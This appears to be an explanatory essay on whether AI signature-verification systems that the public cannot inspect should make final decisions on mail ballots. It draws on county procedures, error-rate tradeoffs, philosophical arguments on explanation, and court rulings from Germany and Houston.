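# Should AI Systems the Public Cannot Inspect Have the Final Say on Whether a Ballot Counts?

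## The proposed bar and the ballot decisions it would cover

Americans who vote by mail sign the outside of an envelope, and in most states election officials must check that the envelope came from the right voter before they open it. About 73 million people, 46% of voters, cast ballots by mail in the 2020 general election, according to the Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project's *Behind the Scenes of Mail Voting* (2021). Comparing that many signatures by eye takes a long time, and some counties use software for part of the work. The software learned the task from examples, which makes it AI in the usual sense.

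In the summer of 2026 Davis Austria, an assistant professor of health informatics at Xavier University of Louisiana, argued in Common Dreams that AI systems "should not make final decisions about whether a ballot counts" if the public cannot understand or meaningfully examine their rules, error rates or decision process. Washington, DC's first ranked-choice election, which took about ten days to tally, prompted the article. Much of the article, which The Fulcrum republished as *A Democracy Cannot Run on an AI Model*, defends slow counting. Austria also wants election offices to explain what each AI system does, who checks it and how voters can verify the evidence.

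Austria's wording is stricter than it looks because it joins rules, error rates and decision process with "or". On a literal reading, a system fails if even one of these is closed to the public. A program with honest, published error rates would still fail if nobody could follow how it reached its answers. But the bar applies only to "final" decisions, so software that fails it could still sort envelopes or advise the people who decide.

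The article's examples also don't match its evidence. The conditions that Austria lists as needing human review all concern the ballot: stray marks, undervotes (fewer choices than the contest allows), overvotes (more than it allows), damaged ballots and unclear intent. But the election software that Austria describes as already in use works on the envelope, to check the voter's identity.

### From envelope to count

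Washoe County, Nevada, which includes Reno, describes its procedure in the Washoe County Registrar of Voters' *Automatic Signature Verification*. If a returned envelope has no signature, staff hold it and contact the voter. If it has one, a machine captures an image of the signature and software compares it with the voter's record. If the match is close enough, the signature is accepted. Otherwise, the envelope is held and election staff compare the signatures themselves. They can accept the signature, and the county challenges it and asks the voter to confirm it only if at least two employees find a reasonable question about whose it is.

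The voter then has until 5 p.m. on the sixth day after Election Day to fix, or "cure," the problem by telephone, in person, by affidavit or online. If the voter confirms in time, the ballot is accepted. Otherwise, the held ballot is rejected without anyone having to make a new decision.

Once an envelope is accepted, workers open it and separate the ballot from it to keep the vote secret. No one can then trace the ballot back to the signature, so a wrong acceptance is permanent, while a wrong hold can be corrected until the cure deadline.

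The next ballot decision is what a mark means. A scanner counts the clear marks. Unclear ones go to adjudication, where someone decides what vote, if any, the mark expresses. The result usually affects only one contest on the ballot, so "whether a ballot counts" is a slightly awkward description of it. In Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, bipartisan teams adjudicate at computer terminals. In 2023, county auditors found that a supervisor could change any ballot without a bipartisan team. The Clark County Audit Department's *The Election Department Fully Resolved Most Findings* (2026) reported that the election department had since dealt with this through a log that senior managers review. But the log showed the full team at each terminal for only 18 of the 24 adjudication sessions that the auditors checked from the 2024 general election.

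Other states differ mostly in how they check the envelope. The National Conference of State Legislatures, in *How States Verify Voted Absentee/Mail Ballots* (2025), counts 32 states that compare signatures. Others check only that the voter signed, and some states require a witness or a notary. Georgia compares an identification number with the voter's record. Minnesota election judges compare signatures only when the identification numbers fail to match. Movement Advancement Project's *Mail Ballot Verification* uses a broader category, and in June 2026 it counted 39 states, plus the District of Columbia, that match either signatures or other identifying information.

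A signature check is not the only way to settle who the voter is, even in a state that relies on one. In November 2026 Arizona voters who dropped off a mail ballot on Election Day could show identification instead. More than 75,000 did so, about a quarter of those who dropped off ballots that day, according to Hupka (2026), in *Did a new voting option help speed up election results in Arizona?*

States differ even more in what happens after a mismatch. Movement Advancement Project's *Signature Cure* counts 32 states, plus the District of Columbia, that require officials to offer voters a chance to cure the defect, and 18 that do not. The Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project recorded that in 2020, Mississippi, Texas, Arkansas, South Dakota and Tennessee rejected ballots over signature defects without letting the voter respond. The same low score from the same software would therefore lead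 to outright rejection in some states but a chance to cure in others.

### How the software compares two signatures

Automatic signature verification software takes an image of the signature on a ballot envelope and scores how closely it matches a signature on file. Hill (2024), in *How many mail ballots make it through the signature verification machine?*, reported that Clark County's two sorting machines can each process about 18,000 signatures an hour. A Nevada regulation, as reproduced by GreenInfo Network, requires the county clerk to test beforehand that such a device captures signatures clearly and accurately.

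The software then has to find the signature in the picture and crop out everything else, such as the printed line, the barcode and the date. If the crop is so tight that it cuts the tail off a letter, or so loose that it leaves in part of the printed line, the software compares a shape that the voter did not write.

It also needs a reference signature from the voter's record, and the choice of signature can affect the result. Clark County's machine uses the last signature on record, Hill reported, whereas the bipartisan team that reviews a doubtful envelope looks at every signature on record. With more samples to compare, a person may clear an envelope that the machine could not. Many voters now register at a motor vehicle office and sign on an electronic pad, and critics quoted in VentureBeat's *Automatic signature verification software threatens to disenfranchise U.S. voters* (2020) pointed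 out that those signatures look different from ink on paper. The Arizona Free Enterprise Club challenged a state policy that let officials use any signature in the registration record as the reference, the Brennan Center recounts. The club lost in the trial court, and the case went to appeal.

The software compares features of the two signature images. Justin O'Donnell of BlueCrest, a company that promotes the technology, lists the shape of the signature, the height and width of loops, pen lifts, pressure points, writing speed, rhythm and stroke order (O'Donnell (2024), in *Understanding Automatic Signature Verification for Election Mail Ballots*). An envelope carries only dried ink, so software can infer speed or stroke order but cannot measure them.

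Parascript, which supplies signature software to election offices, described its program more fully in 2020. The program runs several "verifiers" side by side. Some examine the signature as a whole, while others extract features and compare them using neural networks, which are models that rely on numerical weights set during training instead of rules written by a programmer. The program was trained on hundreds of thousands of genuine and forged signatures. It combines the verifiers' results into a single confidence value. Parascript says a high value indicates a high probability that the same person wrote the signatures being compared, but a county could learn how high only by testing the software on signatures whose writers it already knew.

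The software treats two signatures as a match if their score is at or above a threshold. It accepts envelopes with matching signatures and sends the rest to people. In Clark County, it typically accepts 20 to 25% of envelopes.

### What moving the threshold does

Two error rates depend on where the threshold sits. Write *s* for the score and *t* for the threshold:

- false rejection rate = the probability that *s* < *t*, given a genuine signature
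- false acceptance rate = the probability that *s* ≥ *t*, given a forged one

Raising *t* can only push the false rejection rate up and the false acceptance rate down. Lowering it does the reverse.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the tradeoff between stopping forgeries and matching genuine signatures. Suppose a county receives 100,000 envelopes, 100 of them with forged signatures. At a lenient threshold, the software fails to match 5% of genuine signatures (4,995) and accepts 20% of forgeries (20). At a strict threshold, it fails to match 75% of genuine signatures (74,925) and accepts 1% of forgeries (one). The strict threshold stops 19 more forgeries but leaves 69,930 more genuine signatures unmatched.

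Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to the envelopes below the threshold. Having people review them takes staff time, while letting the software reject them discards valid votes. Because forgeries are rare in this example, a low score is weak evidence of one. At either setting, more than 98% of the envelopes below the threshold come from genuine voters. The same caution applies to Clark County's figures, since nobody supposes that three quarters of its envelopes carry forgeries.

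Those figures do not show whether the county's low acceptance rate comes from a strict threshold, old reference signatures or weak software. Old references are probably part of the cause, since the county's spokeswoman told Hill that signature update forms help raise the machine's acceptance rate. Better images, better reference signatures or a better comparison can reduce both kinds of error at once, which adjusting the threshold cannot do.

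### Four ways a system can be closed to the public

Calling a system opaque can mean several things, and they have different remedies.

The code may be secret because companies often protect their programs as trade secrets. *Algorithmic Elections*, a student note in the Michigan Law Review, describes how this makes it harder for outsiders to check results for accuracy and fairness. Its examples come from criminal trials, where vendors have withheld software that interprets DNA evidence. A contract or statute could open such code to inspection.

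The threshold may be unpublished. The Washoe County Registrar of Voters explains that the software applies a confidence threshold but gives no figure. Publishing the figure would take one line, but voters would learn little from a threshold of 70 on a vendor's private scale without also knowing how many genuine signatures score below 70.

That missing information is the error rates, which may also be unpublished. Parascript claimed the industry's highest accuracy in the article that described its verifiers, but gave no rate. VentureBeat found in 2020 that benchmarks of deployed signature software were hard to find. This is the least excusable kind of secrecy, because a county could measure error rates without access to the code, by feeding the machine signatures of known origin and counting the mistakes. Contracts sometimes prevent outside checks. *Algorithmic Elections* cites the Electronic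 Registration Information Center, an organisation that helps states find outdated voter registrations, whose membership agreement kept states from sharing its data with third parties.

Finally, a model may be fully disclosed and still impossible to follow. If a vendor published every weight in its neural network, anyone with the skill could rerun the program on an envelope and get the same score, but they still wouldn't have a reason for the score that a voter could dispute. *Algorithmic Elections* makes the general point that even the programmers of such models often cannot explain a particular conclusion.

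How much Austria's proposal demands depends on whether it covers this last kind of opacity. Officials could fix secret code, a hidden threshold or missing error rates by publishing the information, and keep using the software, but publishing an unreadable model would not make it readable. If the public must be able to follow the decision process itself, the proposal in effect bans neural networks from having the final say on ballots, however accurate they are.

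### Accepting, rejecting and flagging

Final authority is the power to accept or reject a ballot without requiring a further decision by a person. Washoe County's software has that power only to accept signatures on ballot envelopes, not to reject them. No one reviews an accepted signature unless it is selected for the daily audit, a random sample of at least 1% of the software's acceptances.

The public descriptions do not make this distinction clear. Washoe County states that the technology does not replace the judgment of trained staff, which is true of envelopes below the threshold but hard to reconcile with those above it. Parascript likewise wrote that its product assists officials and never replaces them, but its next paragraph described Denver, where the software verified a large share of ballots and people handled the smaller remainder. Greg Council of Parascript was more careful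 in an interview with EE Times China, calling the product "assistive automation" as opposed to processing with no manual step. That describes the system as a whole, but an individual envelope that scores well may be accepted without one.

Read literally, Austria's proposal would extend to machine acceptance of ballots, which saves counties time. That is a large consequence for an article that focuses on ballots wrongly judged or discarded. A false rejection takes a vote from a particular voter, who can complain if told, while a false acceptance slightly weakens everyone else's vote by adding an invalid one to the count, and may well go unnoticed.

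When the software only flags an envelope, it matters who handles the envelope next. O'Donnell says officials may set aside an envelope below the threshold for further review, or it may trigger a follow-up with the voter. In the second case, a voter who never answers could lose their vote without any person having compared the signatures, which would effectively give the software final authority to reject the ballot.

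Nevada avoids this by having two employees review a ballot after it is scored and before it is challenged. The risk still matters in practice because many voters do not respond to a challenge. All Voting Is Local (2026) found that 70% of challenged ballots in Washoe County were cured in the 2026 primary, up from 35% in 2024.

### What is in use in late 2026

Washoe and Clark counties both rely on machines for final acceptance of envelopes. Colorado lets county clerks use a verification device in place of an election judge's personal review, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *County Mail Ballot Signature Verification Requirements* (2026). An older national count, from Marketplace's *Robots will be verifying some of our ballots. Can we trust them?*, found nearly 30 counties in at least eight states using machine verification in 2020. The same places also use machines to flag envelopes.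 North Carolina's ten-county pilot in 2024 was for evaluation only and affected no ballots, as Brinson Bell (2024) told the participating counties.

Final rejection of a ballot by a machine is probably better treated as a hypothetical. Washoe County's procedure rules it out. But the idea is not far-fetched, because in 2020 VentureBeat, citing a Stanford study, referred to California counties that used signature matching without human review.

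AI adjudication of ballot marks also remains hypothetical. Austria acknowledges that AI is not yet counting votes. The idea dates back to at least 2022. A reading list from the R Street Institute (2024) includes an item from that year by Texas A&M University on how AI could help count ballots with hard-to-read marks.

Austria's proposal names only AI systems, so it would not cover most ordinary ballot scanners, even though their code can be just as secret as a signature program's. A typical scanner finds each oval by its position on the page, measures how much of it is dark and compares the result with a fixed setting. That process is an algorithm, but as *Algorithmic Elections* explains, not all algorithms are AI.

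There is a practical reason to treat the two machines differently. The paper ballot survives the scan, so people can read the same marks again in a recount or in a risk-limiting audit, a hand check of randomly sampled ballots with a set minimum chance of correcting a wrong outcome. Officials can also recheck an accepted envelope, but by then they can no longer remove its ballot from the count.

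## The argument from public inspection and the objections to it

Austria's article gives a conclusion and only some of the reasons for it. Set out in full, the argument might run like this:

1. Every eligible voter has a right to vote.
2. A decision to deny someone that right must be open to challenge.
3. To challenge a decision, people need to know the rules behind it, how often the process makes mistakes, and the reasons for this particular result.
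4. A closed system supplies none of these.
5. So a closed system may not make the final decision to deny a vote.

The first two premises concern fairness to one voter, since the reasons for a decision matter mostly to the person whose ballot is in doubt. The third also concerns public confidence, because error rates matter to everyone who has to decide whether to trust the count.

The conclusion applies only to rejecting ballots. A voter whose envelope the software accepts has lost nothing, so an argument from the right to vote gives no reason to stop a machine from accepting ballots. Austria's proposal also covers acceptance, so it needs a second argument, that the people bound by an election result must be able to check how officials reached it.

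In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Lazar (2022) argues that any reasonably competent citizen must be able to work out whether those who govern are following proper rules and have the right to govern. In one of his examples, a town uses a secret computer draw to appoint 100 litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, a constable orders someone to pick up litter. The draw may have been fair, but the constable can't prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority. A candidate who loses narrowly after uninspectable software accepts 200,000 ballot envelopes could make a similar complaint.

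Lazar thinks officials owe explanations to the whole political community first, and to the person affected second. Suppose a closed system correctly rejects a forged envelope. The forger has no complaint, but the public does, because it can't tell this rejection from a mistaken one.

### Whether a challenge needs the machine's reasons

Premise 3 is weaker for envelopes than it looks. If the software fails to match a voter's signature, the voter doesn't need to show what it got wrong. The voter knows whether they signed the envelope, and in Nevada can settle the matter by confirming that they did. An explanation of the mismatch might help the voter sign more recognisably next time, but the ballot can count without one.

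Unclear marks are different because once workers have separated a ballot from its envelope, the voter can't come forward to say what a mark meant. Any challenge has to come from candidates, parties or observers, who can argue only from the ballot and the rule for reading it. If they don't know the rule, they have very little basis for a challenge.

Premise 3 is also more plausible for challenges to a system as a whole. A voter with shaky handwriting can get one envelope accepted without knowing that the software often fails on shaky handwriting, but anyone trying to get the software changed would need to know that.

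### What publishing the code would achieve

Publishing a system's code or weights does not by itself let voters understand how it reached a decision. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) describes HART, a police risk-assessment tool with nearly 4.5 million decision points, too many for anyone to search for an explanation. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) argues more generally that transparency is not enough for accountability, partly because someone has to understand what an organisation discloses.

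That someone need not be the voter, since computer scientists, party lawyers and journalists can read disclosures on the public's behalf. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was stricter about voting machines in 2009, when it required that citizens be able to check the essential steps without specialist knowledge. Lazar also sets the standard by the ordinary citizen, but says that citizens need to know what rules and evidence an inscrutable model used, whether it treated like cases alike, and who authorised it, and don't need a technical account of how it works.

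Lazar's example of Robodebt, an Australian government system that sent thousands of welfare debt notices, suggests why this could be enough. A class action revealed that the system averaged people's incomes, which it should not have done. That fault could be stated in one sentence. A county could likewise fit much of what voters most need to know about signature software on one page: which signature on file it uses, what the threshold is, who set it, and what happens to envelopes that score below it.

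Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, recommends something similar where explaining every decision isn't feasible: stable, published principles for the system, short letters giving reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed.

### What an error rate leaves out

Suppose a county reports that its software rejects 2% of genuine signatures. The public can compare that rate with those of the alternatives and decide whether to accept it. But a voter whose signature the software rejected can't tell from the rate whether the rejection was a mistake.

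Published error rates also don't show which voters a program wrongly rejects. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) discusses the finding that many datasets allow several quite different models with about the same accuracy. Two signature programs could each wrongly reject 2,000 of the same 100,000 genuine voters, with few voters rejected by both. Their published error rates would be identical, but who lost a vote would depend on which program the county happened to buy. Lazar wants explanations to reveal arbitrary choices of this kind, and also whether a small change in the input would have reversed the result. For a signature, that could mean checking whether a slightly looser crop would have raised the score above the threshold.

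The public learns more from error rates when they are broken down. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat officials and vendors as agents of the public who may put their own interests first. An understaffed office, for instance, has a reason to set a lenient threshold, because every unmatched envelope creates more work for its staff. Cofone and Strandburg would look at which groups bear the errors and whether the errors fall mostly in one direction. Large imbalances would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision-maker could try to rebut.

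This seems close to sufficient for machine acceptance. Lazar allows that explaining the system as a whole matters more when each decision has modest stakes for an individual but the combined stakes are high. Wrongly accepted envelopes fit that description. It is less satisfactory for rejection, because voters can't learn from an average why their own votes didn't count.

### Whether accuracy can justify opacity

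Lazar considers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors understand better. If software wrongly rejected fewer ballots than people do, insisting on explanations would cause some valid ballots to be rejected.

Lazar replies that medicine is unusual because researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. Trust and shared interests are scarce in a contested election, where the losing side has no reason to take a vendor's word. But signature software can be tested, because the voter either did or did not sign the envelope. Lazar contrasts medicine with bail decisions, where no one can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Signature software is closer to medicine in this respect,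 which weakens his reply somewhat.

He also argues from principle that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. This argument counts against software that no one can remove, but less strongly against a program that elected officials could stop using before the next election.

There may be no need to choose between accuracy and explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called the trade-off a myth. One of her examples was COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. Three simple rules based on age and past crimes predicted this equally well. Other findings are more mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which interpretable models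 were slightly less accurate, and another study, on policy problems, that found no direct trade-off. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the question as contentious.

Most of Rudin's examples use tables of facts, such as ages and arrest records, while signatures are images. She wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks dominate image recognition because the data has no noise. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so a more complex model can keep improving. When the same facts can lead to different outcomes, as with rearrest, every model soon reaches a limit, and a simple one often does as well as the others.

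Signature matching doesn't fit neatly into either group. It works on images, but two almost identical signatures could come from one voter or from a voter and a skilled forger, so some noise will remain however good the model is. Rudin's theory therefore doesn't settle whether a readable program could perform as well as a neural network, and someone would have to build one and test it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives a reason to try. Machine learning developed on low-stakes tasks, including handwriting recognition, and habits formed there may not suit decisions where a single error matters.

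Methods the public can understand already exist for other ballot decisions. An ordinary scanner's rule for how dark an oval must be is easy to state. Comparing identification numbers, as Georgia does, is also easy to follow, and a voter who miscopied a digit can see the mistake. A state that wants both automation and reasons for each decision could stop checking handwriting altogether.

### Explanations added after the decision

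A vendor could instead keep its neural network and add a second program to explain the results. Rudin argued in 2018 that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, since one that always matched the original model could replace it. A saliency map, a common method for images, highlights the areas that most influenced the result. On a signature, it might highlight the loop of a "y". The voter would learn that the loop affected the result, but not whether it was too wide, too narrow or badly cropped.

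*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, and people rely on them anyway. It cites a study in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the software highlighted the relevant areas than when it gave only its answer. With the highlighting, the experts were more likely to follow the software when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

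That benefit depends on an expert who can overrule the software, and nobody can do so if the software has final authority. The evidence in Hatherley and colleagues' defence supports giving highlighted images to staff who review doubtful envelopes, but it offers little support for letting software reject those envelopes itself.

### Whether disclosure would help forgers

Officials often defend secrecy by warning that people would game the system. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of this only if four conditions all hold:

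- The system measures an imperfect stand-in for what it should measure.
- The disclosure concerns something that people can change about themselves or their behaviour.
- Changing it is worth the cost.
- The change improves their result without making them any more entitled to it.

Signature software clearly meets three of them. A similar signature is imperfect evidence of identity, forgers can change how they write, and a better imitation doesn't change who signed. The condition about effort is doubtful, because a forger also needs the voter's ballot and a sample of the signature, and gains only one extra vote. But publishing the full model would make one step much easier, because a forger could run practice signatures through it at home until one passed.

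This is a good reason to withhold the weights of a signature model, but not its error rates, which Cofone and Strandburg consider safe to disclose. Learning that the software misses one forgery in five doesn't show a forger how to improve those odds. Some disclosures would also help honest voters. A voter who learns that the machine uses only the latest signature on record can update it, and Cofone and Strandburg don't count that as gaming because the voter is entitled to the result. Gaming is hardly a concern for ballot marks, since a voter who knows the rule will just fill in the oval properly.

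Lazar suggests a secure briefing for elected representatives on information that would help forgers. That is sensible for model weights, but it is not public inspection, because voters would have to trust whoever attended.

Vendors also object that their software is a trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg find this argument weak when a government buys custom software, because the contract already pays for its development. They give the argument more weight for off-the-shelf products, which probably include signature-checking programs sold to many counties, though a contract could still require disclosure.

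### Human reviewers are opaque too

An election worker may compare two signatures in seconds. If asked why they don't match, the worker might mention the slant or the spacing, but no one can check whether that was the reason for the decision or an explanation that came to mind afterwards. A colleague might disagree, and if the county has never tested its staff, their error rates are unknown. The argument's premises imply that the worker is also a closed system and may not make the final decision. Since someone has to decide, the argument seems to rule out too much.

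Software also has some advantages over human reviewers. A county can test it on thousands of known signatures overnight, and can run a disputed envelope again and get the same score. An employee can't review that many signatures in a night, and may judge the same envelope differently when tired. *Algorithmic Elections* notes that software cannot intend to discriminate, although it can reproduce bias from its training data. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues worried in 2019 that people demand more transparency from machines than from one another, and that this double standard could lead officials to choose a worse decision-maker because it is more familiar.

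Lazar answers that institutions have to explain what procedure was followed, on what evidence, and who had authority to decide, but not what went on in anyone's head. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that institutions have developed written criteria, training and panels because human judgement is unreliable. A bipartisan team can say which signatures it compared, what standard it applied and whether its members agreed. But a county could keep a similar record for software, showing the reference signature, the score and the threshold. Lazar accepts that algorithms could in principle meet the same demands, so his answer defends human reviewers without ruling out machines.

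A better reason to prefer people is that others can question them and hold them responsible. An observer can ask a worker to look again, a court can hear the worker's testimony, and a supervisor can retrain or dismiss someone who keeps making mistakes. A court could also question the officials who bought the software and set its threshold, but they could answer only for those choices, because none of them looked at the envelope. When a voter loses a vote, it seems reasonable to want someone who looked at the envelope to answer for the decision.

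The other reply is that a software fault repeats. Suppose 50 workers share 100,000 envelopes equally and one of them is far too strict. That worker's mistakes can affect 2,000 envelopes, while the same fault in a program can affect all 100,000, along with those in every other county using the same version. The fault also affects the same people repeatedly. A voter with a tremor might get a more lenient reviewer next time, but the program will keep failing to match the signature until someone changes the program or the reference signature.

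Georgia had an example of a repeated fault in 2026, though it involved ballot secrecy and ordinary software. Scanners there shuffle electronic ballot records so that no one can tell the order in which people voted. Max Springer used AI tools and public records to undo the shuffle for 1.5 million ballots from the May primary, 98.9% of those cast in person (*An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*, CITP Blog, 2026). The flaw cannot change votes, according to *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (Brumback, 2026).

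A repeated fault can also be easier to fix, because one update may correct every machine, while retraining hundreds of careless workers takes much longer. An update exists for the Georgia flaw, which became public in 2022. But in September 2026 Brumback reported that critics still blamed the state for not fixing the flaw before the November elections. Officials said they had taken steps to address the potential harm.

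Human errors can also repeat if everyone has learned from the same bad manual, so software differs from people in degree here. Repeated faults are mainly a reason for testing and monitoring. A county could catch many of them by measuring errors regularly, even if no one could explain any individual score.

The most consistent response to the double standard is to hold people to the same test. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that an opaque decision procedure can threaten the autonomy of those it affects, whether a person or a machine carries it out. Under the same test, counties would have to publish the standards their reviewers use, test the reviewers on known signatures and record the reasons for each rejection. Austria seems open to this, conceding in Common Dreams that human counting is imperfect and arguing that good election systems produce evidence so that voters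 need not trust "either a person or a machine."

### Whether people accept decisions they cannot follow

Abiri argues that legitimacy depends on whether people subject to a power believe it is exercised rightfully, and that a system can be accurate without earning that belief. He relies on psychologist Tom Tyler's work on procedural justice, which found that people more readily accept decisions, even unfavourable ones, when authorities explain them in ways that signal neutrality and respect. That work predates today's AI, so applying it to a signature-checking program takes some extrapolation.

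Research on AI explanations is less encouraging. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which explanations with no real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones, and a 2021 study in which explanations added after the fact did not improve trust. A county might therefore reassure voters with letters that contain no real information. For this reason, Lazar insists that feeling you understand a decision is not enough.

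There is little direct evidence on how voters respond to automated ballot decisions, so the claim that public inspection would raise confidence in elections is plausible but largely untested. A useful experiment would show people the same rejected envelope with and without a reason, and with and without review by a person. The case for letting a voter challenge a rejection doesn't depend on whether inspection raises confidence.

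### Positions between a ban and no rule

The strictest position would keep opaque AI out of high-stakes decisions. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2017 recommendation by Campolo and colleagues to do this. In elections, such a rule could stop software from even sorting envelopes for human review. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* would allow opaque models only where absolutely necessary, and expresses doubt that such cases exist. Austria's proposal is milder because it lets closed systems advise but not decide.

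The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, would permit signature software under detailed rules. *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025) calls for mandatory human review of flagged ballots and would require a bipartisan team to agree before rejecting one. Voters would get notice and a chance to correct the problem. The paper also suggests requiring enough training data for the kinds of signature that software may struggle with, and calls for independent auditors to test the systems regularly. It would not let vendors or election offices certify their own systems, because vendors have misled officials about reliability and most offices lack the expertise to check.

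Austria cites the Brennan Center's call for safeguards with approval, but the Center's proposals are more permissive than Austria's. They require people to review flagged ballots, so software could still accept the rest on its own. They also give auditors privileged access to the data and send the results to government agencies. Federal officials would publish a list of systems suitable for election use, so the public would know which systems were approved but might not be able to examine them.

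Brookings' *8 best practices for state election officials on AI*, written before the 2024 election, relies more on officials' initiative, urging them to voluntarily adopt measures on AI and discuss its safe and transparent use with the people affected.

R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, is the most welcoming of AI among the four sources here that address elections directly. In *R Sheet On AI and Elections*, McIsaac and Germer argue that officials should encourage productive uses of AI, which could eventually include verifying signatures and analysing stray marks. They acknowledge that relying on it too heavily could cause errors and damage public confidence. They recommend keeping "human touchpoints" and telling the public how election offices use AI, but they don't specify where the touchpoints belong. A weekly check of a few rejected envelopes would arguably qualify,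 as would having a person review every envelope before it is rejected, but only the second would prevent the software from making the final decision.

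## What courts and legislatures have decided

The strictest legal test for closed election technology comes from Germany. In the 2005 federal election, about two million people in five German states voted on computers from the Dutch company Nedap. Voters pressed keys on a panel that looked like a ballot paper, and the machine stored each vote on a removable memory module without producing a paper copy of it. After the polls closed, the machine added up its own records and printed the totals.

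Two people objected to the election. The Interior Ministry had approved the machines after a federal institute tested them, but it refused to release the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets. Parliament rejected both objections in December 2006, and the objectors went to court.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009*, agreed with the complainants about the voting machines. It reasoned that an election hands power from citizens to their representatives, so citizens must be able to verify that this happened lawfully. The public must be able to examine every essential step of an election unless another constitutional interest justifies an exception. For voting computers, this means any citizen must be able to check those steps "reliably and without special expert knowledge."

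The Nedap machines failed in court because nobody could check that they had stored votes correctly. A display confirmed that the machine had registered a vote, but voters couldn't tell whether it had stored the right one. Polling staff could check that the number of votes matched the number of voters, but not that the votes had gone to the right candidates. Reading the memory module a second time would only have repeated any mistake in it.

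Official testing, seals and criminal penalties did not satisfy the German court. It thought that even publishing the source code would add little, since only specialists could assess it, and only long before anyone voted. It also rejected speed as a reason for less checking, because paper counts already produced a provisional result within hours. It did not decide how much weight to give to preventing counting mistakes, since a machine could prevent them and still leave a record for people to check.

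The court struck down the regulation on approving the machines but upheld the statute that permits voting machines in general. It refused to order a new election because nothing suggested that the machines had malfunctioned or that anyone had tampered with them. The objectors won on the point of principle without having to show that any vote had gone to the wrong candidate.

### How the German test would apply to signatures and marks

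The court would accept a machine that printed a paper record for the voter to check, or a scanner that read ballots voters had marked themselves. In either case, people can check the result against the paper without understanding the software. The German test is therefore more lenient than Austria's proposal in one respect, because it allows software that nobody can explain to count votes.

An AI system that adjudicated unclear marks might pass if people could compare its readings with the paper ballots. A neural network would be no worse than an ordinary scanner in this respect.

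Signature checks are a harder case. Checking an envelope seems to be an essential step, because the court held that voters must be able to tell whether their votes enter the result, and a rejected envelope keeps a vote out. But this isn't certain, since the court also accepted that some preparatory work can happen out of public view.

The envelope and the reference signature are still available after the software decides, so people can compare them again, much as they can recount paper ballots. But two untrained people may well disagree about a signature, whereas anyone can read a cross on a ballot. A rejected voter can at least check their own case, but citizens usually can't examine other voters' signatures on file. A later comparison of accepted envelopes could show how many mistakes the software made, but could not undo them.

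A county might instead rely on the German court's exception for postal voting, which allowed less public monitoring because postal voting helps more people take part. Signature software could qualify if postal voting were unworkable without it, but that is difficult to argue when so many American counties compare signatures without it. The software mostly saves time and labour, and the court had already refused to give up public checking for speed.

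### Houston's secret teacher scores

American courts have usually considered closed algorithms from the perspective of the person who lost something. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and one of the clearest rulings on a secret algorithm concerned teachers' jobs.

From 2011 the Houston school district rated teachers partly on a score from the software company SAS. SAS's program compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average, then adjusted the result for statistical uncertainty. A teacher with an adjusted score below −2 fell into the lowest of five bands. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

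SAS kept its code secret from the teachers and the district, and the district did not check the scores. The teachers' expert witness had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, but still could not reproduce the scores. The district also told teachers that it would not promptly correct a score it knew to be wrong, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores.

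In the United States District Court, Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. They could not have their samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court held that due process required giving them a chance to retest the samples. Smith thought the teachers in his case were in the same position, since they too needed a way to find errors in the evidence against them.

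The district replied that the score was only one factor a hearing officer could consider. Smith doubted this because the district was trying to remove 85% of its low scorers. He did not order SAS to reveal anything. If a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact." This is close to Austria's position on ballots, because both let the vendor keep its secrets but bar the government from basing a serious decision on them.

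The ruling has limits as a precedent. It only refused the district's request to end the case before trial, and the teachers lost their other claims. Smith held that even a flawed score could be a rational way to pursue better teaching, and objected instead to the lack of any way to check it. The two sides settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017), and no higher court ruled on the question. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

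If a machine rejected a voter's ballot with no explanation and no chance to respond, the voter would have a complaint much like the teachers'. The comparison is weaker when the voter can respond, because voters know whether they signed the envelope, while teachers can't prove they are effective by saying so. Someone else can also still examine the signature, which is what the air traffic controllers had wanted. And a county can correct its decision on one envelope without affecting the others.

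The Houston case is much less useful to people who object to software accepting ballots. A candidate who suspects that the software accepted forgeries would need a different legal theory.

### Wisconsin's limits on a secret risk score

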